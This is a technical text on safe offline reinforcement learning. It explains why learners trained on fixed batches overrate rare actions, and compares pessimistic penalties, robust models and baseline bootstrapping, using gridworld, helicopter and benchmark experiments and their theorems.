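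The winner's curse described earlier makes the highest of several equally precise estimates too high. When some estimates are less precise than others, the highest is also likely to be among the least precise. An average based on one record has a standard error 100 times that of an average based on 10,000 similar records, so most of the extreme estimates are for rare actions.

A larger batch can at first worsen the problem before reducing it. Suppose the hospital's doctors choose each alternative treatment for one patient in 10,000, and the learner gives any treatment missing from the batch the lowest possible value. The learner can then overestimate only treatments that appear in the batch.

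| Patients in the batch | Chance that some alternative has a perfect record |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% |

The risk is highest when each alternative appears about once on average. The batch is then large by ordinary standards, and 99.5% of it is data on the standard treatment.

### How a false value spreads

In a sequential problem, one false estimate can change decisions in many other states. Most learners estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose two actions in state A give no immediate reward. One leads to state B, whose true value is 0.5, and the other to state C, whose true value is 0.6. Both actions appear in the batch thousands of times, but in B a bad action has a single lucky record, which raises the estimate for B to 1. With γ = 0.95, the learner values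 the move to B at 0.95 and the move to C at 0.57, so from A it always goes to B. Counting the records for A would not reveal the mistake, because they are plentiful and correct.

The same calculation spreads the error to earlier states. Ten steps before B, the false value still contributes 0.60, which may exceed every accurate estimate.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a related problem with state-action pairs that never appear in the batch. No record updates their estimates, so they keep their starting values, and the learner may select one that happens to be high when it takes the maximum. If the learner stores its estimates in a table, the analyst can prevent this by starting every entry at the lowest possible value. In the experiments described next, Laroche and colleagues tried both the highest and lowest possible starting values, and used the lowest because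 the highest gave terrible policies. Low starting values do not protect against pairs whose only record was a lucky one.

### The gridworld experiment

Their 2019 paper measured how often batch learning goes badly wrong. The first test used a grid of 25 squares in which an agent starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the top right. The agent chooses to move up, down, left or right, and goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. With γ = 0.95, the best policy has a value of 0.6, equivalent to reaching the goal in about 10 steps. The baseline has a value of 0.4, equivalent to about 18 steps.

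Laroche and colleagues generated batches of 10 to 10,000 trajectories from the baseline, trained a policy on each batch with each method, and computed the policy's true value. They did this 100,000 times. For each method they reported the mean value and the 1% CVaR, which is the mean value over the worst 1% of runs.

| Method | How it chooses a policy | Mean value | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
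| Ordinary batch learning | Finds the best policy in a model built from counts | Above the baseline but well below the optimum | Very poor, at times even with large batches |
| High-Confidence Policy Improvement | Mixes a learned policy with the baseline and keeps the mixture with the highest lower bound | Cautious on small batches, slightly better than ordinary learning on large ones | Nearly safe |
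| Worst-case model (Robust MDP) | Finds the policy that does best in the least favourable model consistent with the data | Below ordinary learning | Too low to appear on the chart |
| Penalty method (RaMDP) | Subtracts more from an action's reward the rarer its records are | One of the two highest | Below the baseline on small batches |
| Baseline copying, strict version | Keeps the baseline's probability for any action with too few records | Just behind the two highest | Slightly behind the relaxed version |
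| Baseline copying, relaxed version | Can lower that probability but not raise it | One of the two highest | Above the baseline |

Ordinary batch learning did not improve steadily as batches grew. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the catastrophic policies it fairly often learned. The baseline took some actions very rarely, so even a large batch contained some state-action pairs only once or twice. The learner then exploited nonexistent opportunities, which the researchers call "chimaeras".

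Random slips in the grid can create such an opportunity. Suppose the batch contains many records of the agent trying to move right from a certain square, and 75% of them succeeded. It contains only one record of the agent trying to move down from there, and that time the agent slipped to the right. The model built from these counts gives "down" a 100% chance of moving the agent right, so "down" looks like a better way to go right than "right". In the true grid, choosing "down" moves the agent down, away from the goal, 75% of the time. The learned policy repeats this choice whenever the agent returns to the square, so one misleading record can add many steps.

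The worst-case model failed because its policies were too cautious. They stayed in the centre of the grid, where the batch had the most data, and did not head for the goal. There, the data made a reward of zero fairly certain. Near the goal, some moves had so few records that they looked dangerous under the least favourable model.

The penalty method's results depended on κ, a parameter that sets the size of the penalty. At κ = 0.003 the method worked very well on average, but some runs on small batches were catastrophic. At 0.004 or above, its policies avoided the goal, as the worst-case model's did, and at 0.002 or below it behaved like ordinary learning. For this grid, the method's theory gave κ = 100, more than 30,000 times the value that worked.

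For High-Confidence Policy Improvement, Laroche and colleagues used the t-test because they found the truncated bound too conservative and the bootstrap too slow. They also simplified the search described earlier by learning one policy, mixing it with the baseline in steps of 10%, and returning the mixture with the highest lower bound. They tried values of the error probability δ from 0.1 to 1 and reported the results for 0.9, which gave the best compromise between mean and worst-case performance. At δ = 1, the mean was higher but the method was strongly unsafe on small batches.

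A bound with δ = 0.9 has a confidence level of only 10%. With the t-test, this bound lies above the average of the weighted returns and rises as those returns vary more, so ranking mixtures by it favours uncertain ones. The bound therefore cannot explain why this version was nearly safe. Mixing with the baseline may be part of the reason, because it limits the damage a bad learned policy can do.

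Baseline copying also has a parameter, the number of records an action needs before the learner may favour it. With a threshold of 20, both versions were safe and came close to the optimum on large batches. The strict version was slightly unsafe with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories.

### Data from a random policy

To find out how much the source of the data mattered, Laroche and colleagues repeated the test with the same grid and baseline, but with batches from a policy that chose all four moves with equal probability. Ordinary learning now improved steadily with batch size and was safe with batches of 100 trajectories or more.

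This is the most direct evidence in the paper that rare actions cause the catastrophes, because the learner and the environment stayed the same. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, though, because a randomly moving agent takes much longer than the baseline to reach the far corner, so 100 of its trajectories contain many more steps.

The other methods benefited less. The penalty method no longer improved on ordinary learning, and it was harder to improve on the baseline with High-Confidence Policy Improvement. The worst-case model still performed too badly to appear on the chart of the worst runs.

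Baseline copying remained well ahead in the worst 1% of runs, but it was not completely safe with 20 trajectories or fewer and a threshold of 10 or less. The strict version now did slightly better than the relaxed one. When the baseline collects the data, the actions it seldom takes tend to be worse than average, so the relaxed version gains by dropping them. A random policy takes good and bad actions equally often, so an action's low count is unrelated to its quality.

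### Random environments and a helicopter

A single grid might suit one method, so the next test generated a new environment for each of 100,000 runs. Each environment had 50 states according to the main text but 25 according to the appendix. Each state had four actions, each action could lead to four states, and the only reward was for reaching the hardest state to reach. The baselines' values ranged from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way from a random policy's value to the optimum.

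With the weakest baselines, almost any sensible policy was an improvement. Ordinary learning and the penalty method did best, both on average and in the worst runs, while baseline copying was too conservative on small batches. With the strongest baselines, ordinary learning was close behind the others on average, but only baseline copying was safe in the worst 1% of runs, and even it became slightly unsafe when its threshold was very low. The penalty method was unsafe whenever the baseline was strong or the batch small, although it had succeeded in the grid.

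Unsafe policies were not always catastrophic here. Laroche and colleagues scored policies on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the optimum. With the strongest baselines, a score of −0.5 is a loss of only 5% of the distance between a random policy and the optimum, and they note that such a policy is still good.

The last test used a simulated helicopter, whose state consists of two coordinates and two speeds. At each step, the agent accelerates forwards, backwards or not at all in each of two directions, which gives nine actions. If the helicopter goes too fast, the flight ends with a reward of −1. If it leaves the area, the reward is between −1 and 10, depending on how close it is to a target corner.

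The same state almost never occurs twice, so the learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. To decide when to copy the baseline, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count of each state-action pair with a sum that gave nearby recorded states more weight. They generated 20 batches of each size and trained 15 networks on each batch, for 300 runs per setting.

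With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, ordinary DQN was significantly worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. Baseline copying beat the baseline's average at every threshold from 1 upwards, and its worst 10% of runs beat the baseline's worst 10% once the threshold reached 8. The penalty method scored far below the baseline at every setting tested.

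Both bad batches and randomness in training caused DQN to fail. In a preliminary trial, DQN learned very different policies from the same batch of 10,000 steps depending on the random numbers used in training, so an analyst who trained one network on one batch could get a good policy or a terrible one. The average score on that batch was 1.7, compared with −0.5 over all batches of that size.

### Limits of these comparisons

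Laroche and colleagues chose each method's settings by testing the resulting policies in the true environment. An analyst with only a batch cannot do this, and the narrow range of penalties that worked in the grid shows how much a wrong setting can hurt performance.

Baseline copying also worked in the grid with a threshold of 20, far below the roughly 8 million records of each pair given earlier as sufficient for its guarantee. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, say that researchers commonly tune this threshold because existing methods need so many samples. The experiments are therefore evidence that copying the baseline works in these environments, but the theorem does not account for the safety they found.

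The worst-case and penalty methods also ran without their safety test, which keeps the baseline unless the new policy is provably good enough. No new policy passed that test in these experiments, so Laroche and colleagues reported the policies the methods would have deployed without it. For the worst-case model, the test rejected every policy learned from fewer than 50,000 trajectories. With the test, both methods would have safely kept the baseline at these batch sizes but improved nothing. The catastrophes show what the search can produce when its result goes unchecked.

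CVaR also differs from the safety criterion, which limits how often a policy falls short of the baseline but not by how much. If the mean of the worst 1% of runs is above the baseline, then at least 99% of runs are above it too, but the reverse does not follow. If 0.5% of policies have a value of 0 and the rest have a value of 0.5, the 1% CVaR is 0.25, well below the grid's baseline of 0.4. Yet the method still meets the safety criterion at δ = 0.05, because its failure rate is only a tenth of the 5% that a user might accept.

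### Extrapolation error in neural networks

The helicopter's network had to estimate values for state-action pairs that were not in the batch. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates of such pairs. A table can start every unseen pair at the lowest possible value, but a neural network estimates unseen pairs from the ones it has learned, and those estimates can be high.

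They identify three sources of the error. The batch may contain nothing similar to the action in question. Or it may contain the action but misrepresent where it leads, as with the single slip in the grid. Finally, training gives each record equal weight, so the network fits common pairs best even if the new policy will mostly use others.

Extrapolation can make an estimate too low or too high, but maximisation selects the ones that are too high. A learner that can act in the environment corrects such mistakes, because it tries the overrated action and gets a worse result than estimated. A learner with a fixed batch can't try the action, so each round of training can build on the same inflated estimate.

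Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their learner, DDPG, uses one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates. They trained it on three kinds of batch:

- a million steps from an agent that was still learning and added heavy random noise to its actions, which gave a wide variety of states and actions;
- the growing records of a second DDPG agent, with both agents learning from the same data at the same time;
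- a million steps from a fully trained expert.

In all three cases, the learner with no control over data collection did significantly worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The second case is the most revealing because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, yet their performance differed greatly in every trial. Only one agent's choices determined what went into the batch, so that agent's mistakes showed up in the data. With the expert's data, the learner overestimated the value of actions the expert never took and soon began choosing them.

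All three batches were large, so a shortage of records cannot explain the failures. The first was also deliberately varied, which suggests that variety alone does not prevent such failures when actions are continuous and no batch can include them all.

To test this explanation, Fujimoto and colleagues built a learner that considers only actions similar to those in the batch. Its value estimates were stable, and it matched or outperformed the behaviour policy in every task. This supports their explanation, although the new learner differed from DDPG in other ways, such as favouring the lower of two value estimates. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same pattern in Atari video games. With data from a single behaviour policy, the existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and the algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

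### Small and narrow batches since 2025

Newer methods try to avoid extrapolation error, but it still occurs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists very high predicted values followed by poor real results as a common failure. It suggests measuring how far a policy's actions are from the nearest recorded ones. Small batches cause a second problem, even for methods designed to stay close to the data.

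*Sparse-Reg* (Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup, 2025) tested three such methods on simulated robots, using between 5,000 and 100,000 recorded steps. Standard benchmarks provide a million or more. With 10,000 steps from an expert on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the methods scored 218, 199 and −485. With 100,000 steps, one of them, implicit Q-learning, scored about 11,000 in its best configuration.

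The small batch contained enough information to learn a much better policy. Arnob and colleagues set most of the network's connections to zero, which limits how closely it can fit the data. The table gives the score of implicit Q-learning on HalfCheetah with different shares of the connections kept.

| Recorded expert steps | 80% of connections | 25% of connections | 5% of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
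| 5,000 | −183 | −323 | 2,455 |
| 10,000 | −280 | 92 | 8,522 |
| 50,000 | 6,686 | 10,645 | 9,939 |
| 100,000 | 10,728 | 11,117 | 10,574 |

The likely cause is overfitting, in which the network learns the peculiarities of the recorded steps instead of a pattern that applies elsewhere. The same problem appeared when the network simply imitated the expert, which involves no value estimates. As training went on, it predicted the recorded actions more accurately but did worse on 200,000 held-out steps. Fixing inflated values would therefore not be enough here. However, the study did not measure how much inflated values contributed to the poor scores of the three reinforcement learning methods, and each score is an average over only five training runs. The researchers also chose the share of connections based on results in the simulator.

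Better data did not always produce a better policy. On HalfCheetah, implicit Q-learning scored 3,699 when trained on 5,000 steps from a mediocre policy, but only 20 when trained on 5,000 steps from an expert. This may be because the expert's data cover fewer situations, so a small mistake takes the robot into a situation the data don't cover. The two other robots did not show this difference.

Baseline copying can also fail when data are rare. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) tested baseline copying and a method that penalises uncertain values on four simulated problems. Each method was trained 1,000 times for each batch size, and the paper reported the mean and the 1% CVaR. In Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes, the policies that both methods learned from small batches failed to reach the goal and still risked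 falling into a hole.

One reason is that the baseline was itself unsafe. Half of its behaviour was random, so copying it also copied its dangerous moves. Another reason is that the threshold was low: in three of the four problems, including Frozen Lake, the learner could favour any action with more than three records. An action that ends in disaster one time in five has a 41% chance of showing no disaster in four records.

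Galesloot and colleagues then removed every action whose worst plausible risk of reaching an unsafe state was too high. This generally improved the worst runs more than the average. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with this restriction did better than the average run without it, at every batch size. However, the researchers told only the restricted methods which states were unsafe and which moves between states were possible.

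## Worst-case models and penalties for uncertain actions

The catastrophic policies came from searches that treated every estimate as accurate. A lower bound can prevent this if the learner uses it during the search, not only in a final test. Suppose one action has 1,000 records with an average return of 0.60, and another has two records with an average of 1.0. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 gives lower bounds of 0.56 and 0.13. A learner that ranks actions by their lower bounds therefore picks the first, even though the second has the higher average. Researchers call this approach pessimism, which means ranking actions or policies by a low estimate that falls as uncertainty grows.

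The comparison needs both bounds to hold at once. Splitting δ between them ensures this, and it lowers the second bound to 0.04 while barely changing the first. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) splits δ across A actions by subtracting √( ln(2A/δ) / (2N) ) from each action's average, where N is the number of records for that action. In the hospital example, with 50 alternatives tried once each, the penalty for each alternative is 1.95, so even one that succeeded has a negative bound. If 5,000 patients had received the standard treatment, an alternative would need 21 successes in 21 trials to replace it.

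### Planning in the worst plausible model

In a sequence of decisions, the learner is also uncertain about where each action leads. The usual description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, estimate the transition probabilities from counts and then allow for an error around each estimate. They assume known rewards for simplicity, but rewards can have intervals too. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities for every state s and action a differ from the estimates by a total of at most

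e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( S·A·2^S / δ ) ),

where S is the number of states and the total adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. A robust Markov decision process contains every model within these limits. The learner looks for the policy with the highest value in whichever of these models is worst for it.

Moving probability m from one next state to another changes the total difference between the distributions by 2m, so the worst model can move e/2 from the best next states to the worst one. In a grid of 25 squares with four moves, e is about 7.06/√N at δ = 0.05. If a move went in the intended direction in 75% of its records, it does so in the worst model only 40% of the time with 100 records, and 64% with 1,000. With 12 records or fewer, e exceeds 2, the largest possible difference between two distributions, so the worst model can use any distribution. The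 single lucky slip that misled ordinary learning therefore cannot make a move look good. But a useful move with 12 records looks just as bad, which helps to explain why the worst-case policies in the gridworld experiment stayed where data were plentiful.

If the true model is in the set, a policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its true value. This holds for all policies at once, because the probability that the set excludes the true model doesn't depend on the policy. The learner can therefore search any number of policies and compute the final bound from the same data, without splitting the batch. The drawback is the factor 2^S inside the logarithm, which makes the intervals wide when there are many states.

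### Worst-case value and worst-case improvement

The standard safety test for a robust policy compares its value in the worst model with the baseline's value in the best model. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject an obvious improvement. In their example, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline at the first step. Both policies then reach the same poorly understood state, where they take the same action and earn either −10 or +10.

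| | If the uncertain action earns −10 | If it earns +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −10 | 10 |
| New policy | −9 | 11 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The standard test compares −9 with 10 and keeps the baseline, but the baseline would also fail this test against itself. The new policy is better by 1 in both models, so the analyst can choose it without knowing which model is true.

They therefore propose maximising the worst-case improvement:

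choose π to maximise min over models M of [ V_M(π) − V_M(π_base) ],

where V_M is the value in model M and π_base is the baseline. Both values now come from the same model, so the uncertainty they share cancels. Testing the difference between two policies on the same trajectories saved data for a similar reason. The baseline's improvement over itself is always 0, so the solution is never worse than the baseline if the true model is in the set. The learner can also change the policy in well-understood states and keep the baseline elsewhere, instead of accepting or rejecting a whole new policy.

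The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose one change improves on the baseline by 1 in the first of two models and by 0 in the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2 in both models.

The drawback is the computing time. To find the worst model for one policy, a program can work backwards from later states and choose the worst transitions for each state and action separately, which takes a manageable amount of time. For the difference between two policies, a transition that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline even more, so the worst choice in one state depends on the choices in others. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the new policy is fixed and only its worst-case improvement has to be found. This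 means that every known algorithm that solves all cases can take time that grows explosively with the size of the problem.

The practical version of the method assumes that the estimated transitions for the baseline's own actions are exact. The baseline then has the same value in every model, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust one. The assumption is plausible when the baseline produced a large batch, but less so in states it seldom visits. An error in those states can invalidate the guarantee.

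In tests on a simulated website with 36 states, averaged over 40 runs, this version reliably returned safe policies and improved on the baseline far more than the other methods when data were scarce. The policy that was best in the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. The data came from a uniformly random policy, so the main justification for the method's assumption did not apply, but the method still did well.

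It also did best in most cases in a second test, which involved buying and selling energy with a battery. The analyst knew how the battery worked and had to estimate only the transitions among ten price levels, which takes far less data than estimating transitions for all 1,000 combinations of state and action.

### Subtracting a penalty

A simpler method keeps the estimated model and lowers the reward of uncertain actions. In the version that Petrik and colleagues analyse, the adjusted reward is

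r(s, a) − (γ R_max / (1 − γ)) · e(s, a),

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. Any standard planning program can then find the best policy, and a policy's value with these rewards is a valid lower bound on its true value. However, the bound is never higher than the one from the worst model. The penalty assumes that a mistaken transition could cost as much as the largest possible future return, wherever it happens.

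In the 25-square grid with γ = 0.95, the penalty is about 134/√N, so an action with 1,000 records loses 4.2 at each step, even though no reward is larger than 1. This is why the theoretical penalty in the gridworld experiment was so far above the setting that worked.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, apply the penalty while calculating values. Their method starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty b(s, a), and replaces any negative result with 0. It then picks the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value when calculating the previous step.

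The penalty stops false values from spreading. In the earlier example, one lucky record in state B drew the learner away from the better state C. With the penalty, that record's action no longer has the highest estimate in B, so the learner goes to C.

The penalty only has to cover the error in the value being calculated, not every possible error in the transition probabilities. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a separate part of the batch for each round of the calculation, so the values from one round are independent of the data in the next. This lets them replace ln(2^S), which grows in proportion to the number of states S, with a term that grows only as the logarithm of S.

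A third approach puts limits on the value function instead of the model. Feng and colleagues use as their lower bound the smallest value given by any function that fits the data, and they measure the fit with a single number for the whole batch, called a kernel Bellman loss. This limit on the total error prevents every estimate from being wrong by its full margin at once, which can happen in a model with separate limits for each action. Analysts can also use the resulting intervals to diagnose and correct estimates from other methods. The method evaluates a given policy, but a learner could in principle search for the policy with the highest bound.

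### The main theorem

Suppose the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors for all states and actions, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Let π̂ be the policy that the pessimistic method returns and π any other policy. Then

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · Σₜ E_π[ b(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where values are total rewards and the average is over the states and actions that π would meet at each step t. Jin and colleagues state this for the best policy, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a discounted version for any comparison policy.

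The proof extends the earlier argument for choosing the policy with the highest lower bound. Here the estimate for π is too low by at most 2b at each step, because the raw estimate may be too low by up to b and the penalty subtracts another b.

For example, if π takes ten steps and incurs a penalty of 0.01 at each, π̂ is worse than π by at most 0.2 out of a possible total of 10. Poor data on actions that π never takes do not affect this limit. If π has a 50% chance of taking an action with a penalty of 1 at one of the steps, the limit rises to about 1.2.

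Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show what happens without the penalty. Let u(π) be the possible error in the estimated value of π, and let α be the fraction of the full penalty that the learner applies. The shortfall against π is then at most

(1 + α) · u(π) + (1 − α) · max u,

where max u is the largest possible error for any policy. If u(π) is 0.02 and max u is 0.9, the limit is 0.92 without a penalty and 0.04 with the full penalty. An ordinary learner needs data on every policy because a single large overestimate can attract it. A pessimistic learner needs data on only one good policy. Buckman and colleagues argue that the unpenalised limit is often realistic, because most possible policies are bad and have little data, so an overestimated policy is likely to be a bad one.

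The theorem also supports a form of safe policy improvement. If π is the baseline, π̂ is worse by at most twice the total penalty the baseline would incur. That limit is small if the baseline produced a large batch, and it can serve as the margin ζ. The estimated value of π̂ is also a high-confidence lower bound on its true value, so an analyst who needs a stricter guarantee can compare the estimate with the required level.

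### What the theorem assumes

Jin and colleagues require the recorded state to contain everything from the past that affects the next reward and state. Hospital records would violate this if doctors chose treatments after noticing symptoms that they did not write down. The treatment would then carry information about the patient that is missing from the recorded state, and more records would not correct the resulting error. The behaviour policy can change as it learns, however, which the proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues doesn't allow because it assumes independent records.

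The penalties must also be valid, and this is difficult with too many states to count. Jin and colleagues provide a valid penalty for linear problems, in which the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. Their penalty is

b(s, a) = β · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),

where φ lists the features of the state and action, and the matrix Λ records how much data the batch contains in each direction of the feature space. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root becomes 1/√(N + 1), so this is a count penalty extended to cases where different states share information. The assumption is stronger than the one in the worst cases described earlier, where only the Q-functions were linear. That is why those results do not contradict this theorem.

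The penalties in the proofs are not ones an analyst could use directly. The multiplier β contains an unspecified constant. For single decisions with several states, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of √( 2000 · ln(2SA/δ) / N ). Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each state-action pair instead gives √( ln(2SA/δ) / (2N) ). With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, reducing the penalty to 0.1 takes about 1.7 million records of a pair with the first formula and 415 with the second. The larger constant makes their proof work, and they are mainly interested in how the shortfall changes with the amount of data.

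On that question they find that the average shortfall against the best policy is at most proportional to

√( S·C / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) ),

ignoring logarithms, where N is now the number of records in the batch and C is the best policy's density ratio. They also prove a limit that no method can beat. At γ = 0.95, their method may need 400 times as many records as that limit implies, a gap they expect tighter penalties to close. If nearly all the data come from the best policy, the shortfall falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N, and the learner does not need to be told that the data are so good.

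### The objection from worst-case analysis

A pessimistic learner also rejects good actions that have few records. Suppose one action is known to succeed 60% of the time, and a second has been tried twice. A learner that compares averages switches to the second action if both trials succeeded, but one that compares Hoeffding lower bounds never switches, because even two successes give a bound of only 0.13. The table shows each method's average loss compared with always choosing the better action.

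| True success rate of the second action | Loss from picking the higher average | Loss from picking the higher lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.032 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.072 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

With only two actions, pessimism has a much larger worst-case loss than picking the highest average. It does better when there are many rare actions. In the hospital example with 50 poor alternatives, picking the highest average loses about 0.51, while picking the highest lower bound loses nothing.

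Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, make this objection precise for single decisions with a fixed number of records for each action. They consider rules that pick the action with the highest value of

average + α/√N.

Here α can be negative (pessimism), zero (picking the highest average) or positive (optimism, which favours rarely tried actions). They prove that all these rules have the same worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too far from zero. The worst-case loss depends on the action with the fewest records, and no rule can reliably determine whether that action is the best.

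They also show that for any rule, there are problems on which its loss is larger, by an arbitrarily large factor, than the loss of the best reasonable rule for that problem.

Jin and colleagues judge pessimism optimal by a different criterion, so their claim only seems to contradict this result. Xiao and colleagues point out that that criterion in effect adjusts each problem for how uncertain the best policy's value is. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the data cover the best action to a stated degree. Both approaches give less weight to problems in which the best action is almost missing from the batch, where pessimism does badly.

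Xiao and colleagues then defend pessimism by dividing a rule's loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if one already knew which action was best. By this measure, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the loss from the other two rules can be arbitrarily larger. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites this defence and gives a related guarantee for sequential problems. The criterion shows that pessimism works well when the data are informative about the best action, which an analyst usually cannot check, but not that pessimism is always the right choice.

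To measure how often pessimism helps, Xiao and colleagues simulated problems in which a random half or quarter of the actions had plenty of data. With two actions, pessimism and optimism each did better on half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100%. The simulations may understate pessimism's advantage because they chose the well-recorded actions at random, whereas a competent behaviour policy tends to record good actions more often.

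The case for pessimism is more direct when replacing a working policy, because the safety criterion penalises only a policy that falls below the required level. These comparisons instead count a missed improvement as equal to a loss of the same size. In the two-action example, pessimism may miss a gain of 0.40, but it never replaces the established action with a worse one.

Even with good data, pessimism can do much worse than simply picking the most common action. This happens when there is only one state and the best action makes up more than half the records. The error from picking the most common action then shrinks exponentially as the batch grows, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their penalty is optimal both in this case and when the best action is rarer. With several states, picking the most common action can fail however large the batch is, because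 the best action may be common overall but rare in some states.

### Penalties for neural networks

A neural network has no count for each state and action, so uncertainty has to be measured another way. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only theoretically justified measure then available was the trivial one, which assumes that any departure from the recorded behaviour could be as harmful as possible. Using it amounts to penalising a policy for differing from the behaviour policy.

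They tested such a penalty on four simplified Atari games, with 500,000 recorded steps from policies that ranged from nearly optimal to random. An ordinary learner did well with varied data and badly with data from a nearly optimal policy. The penalised learner matched the nearly optimal policy and improved somewhat on more random ones, except in Freeway, where it barely improved on imitation even though the ordinary learner came close to the best possible score on some batches.

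Unlike a count penalty, a penalty of this kind does not shrink as the batch grows, so the learner may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues consider reducing α to compensate, but point out that finding the right value would again mean trying policies in the real environment.

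## Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

A penalty makes the learner avoid actions with few records. Another option is to keep the baseline's behaviour wherever records are few and improve it elsewhere, as the abstention method described earlier does for single decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) similarly divide methods for sequential problems into those that lower the estimated values of uncertain actions and those that restrict the policies the learner may return.

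The difference matters near the goal of the 25-square grid, where records are scarce. Heavily penalised policies avoided those squares because of this scarcity. A learner that copies the baseline there can still reach the goal, because the baseline's moves eventually lead to it.

The best-known method of the second kind is the baseline copying tested in that grid, which Laroche and colleagues call "Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB). It requires the baseline's probability of taking each action, whereas High-Confidence Policy Improvement requires only a level of performance to beat.

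### How the copying works

The analyst chooses a threshold m, counts the records of each state-action pair, and classes pairs with fewer than m records as rare. The learner builds a model of the environment from the counts, as in ordinary batch learning. Starting from the baseline policy, it computes the value of every action in the model. Then, in each state, it gives every rare action the baseline's probability and puts the remaining probability on the non-rare action with the highest value. This changes the values, so the learner recomputes them and repeats the update until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that the result is the best policy in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline on rare pairs.

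They illustrate one round with a single state and four actions, two of them rare. The record counts below are added for illustration and assume 80 visits to the state and a threshold of 20.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Strict copying | Relaxed copying | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (rare) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
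| 3 | 24 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 (rare) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The strict version moves a probability of 0.4 from action 2 to action 3, which raises the estimated average from 2.6 to 3.0. Ordinary learning always takes action 4, for an estimated average of 4.0. If the estimate for action 4 is a fluke and its true value is 0, ordinary learning gets 0, the baseline gets 1.8 and the strict version gets 2.2. The strict version still gains 0.4 over the baseline because both take actions 1 and 4 equally often, so any error in those two estimates cancels.

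Copying also limits how far a false value spreads to other states. In the earlier example, one lucky record raised the estimate for state B from 0.5 to 1, above the 0.6 of the better state C. If the baseline takes that record's action in B 1% of the time, the copying learner gives the false value a weight of 1%. This puts its estimate for B at about 0.505, so the learner goes to C.

### Why the relaxed version has no guarantee

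The relaxed version may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. In the example, it also moves the 0.1 on action 1 to action 3, because the estimate for action 1 is low. If q is the true value of action 1, the gain over the baseline is

0.4 + 0.1 · (3 − q),

which is negative when q is above 7. Eight unlucky records could hide such a value. The relaxed version therefore relies on an estimate that does not affect the strict version's gain, and the safety theorem does not cover it.

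It did better in most of the 2019 experiments, but this depended on the baselines' rare actions tending to be bad, which the theorem does not assume.

### The safety theorem

Let π̂ be the policy that the strict version returns, π_b the baseline, V_max the largest possible size of a return, and V_M(π) the value of a policy π in the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, V(π̂) is at least V(π_b) − ζ, where

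ζ = (4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/m) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − [ V_M(π̂) − V_M(π_b) ].

The square root bounds the total error in the estimated transition probabilities of a pair with m records. That error can recur at every step, so the formula multiplies it by the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The factor of 4 allows for errors in the values of both policies. The bracket is the model's predicted improvement. If it exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

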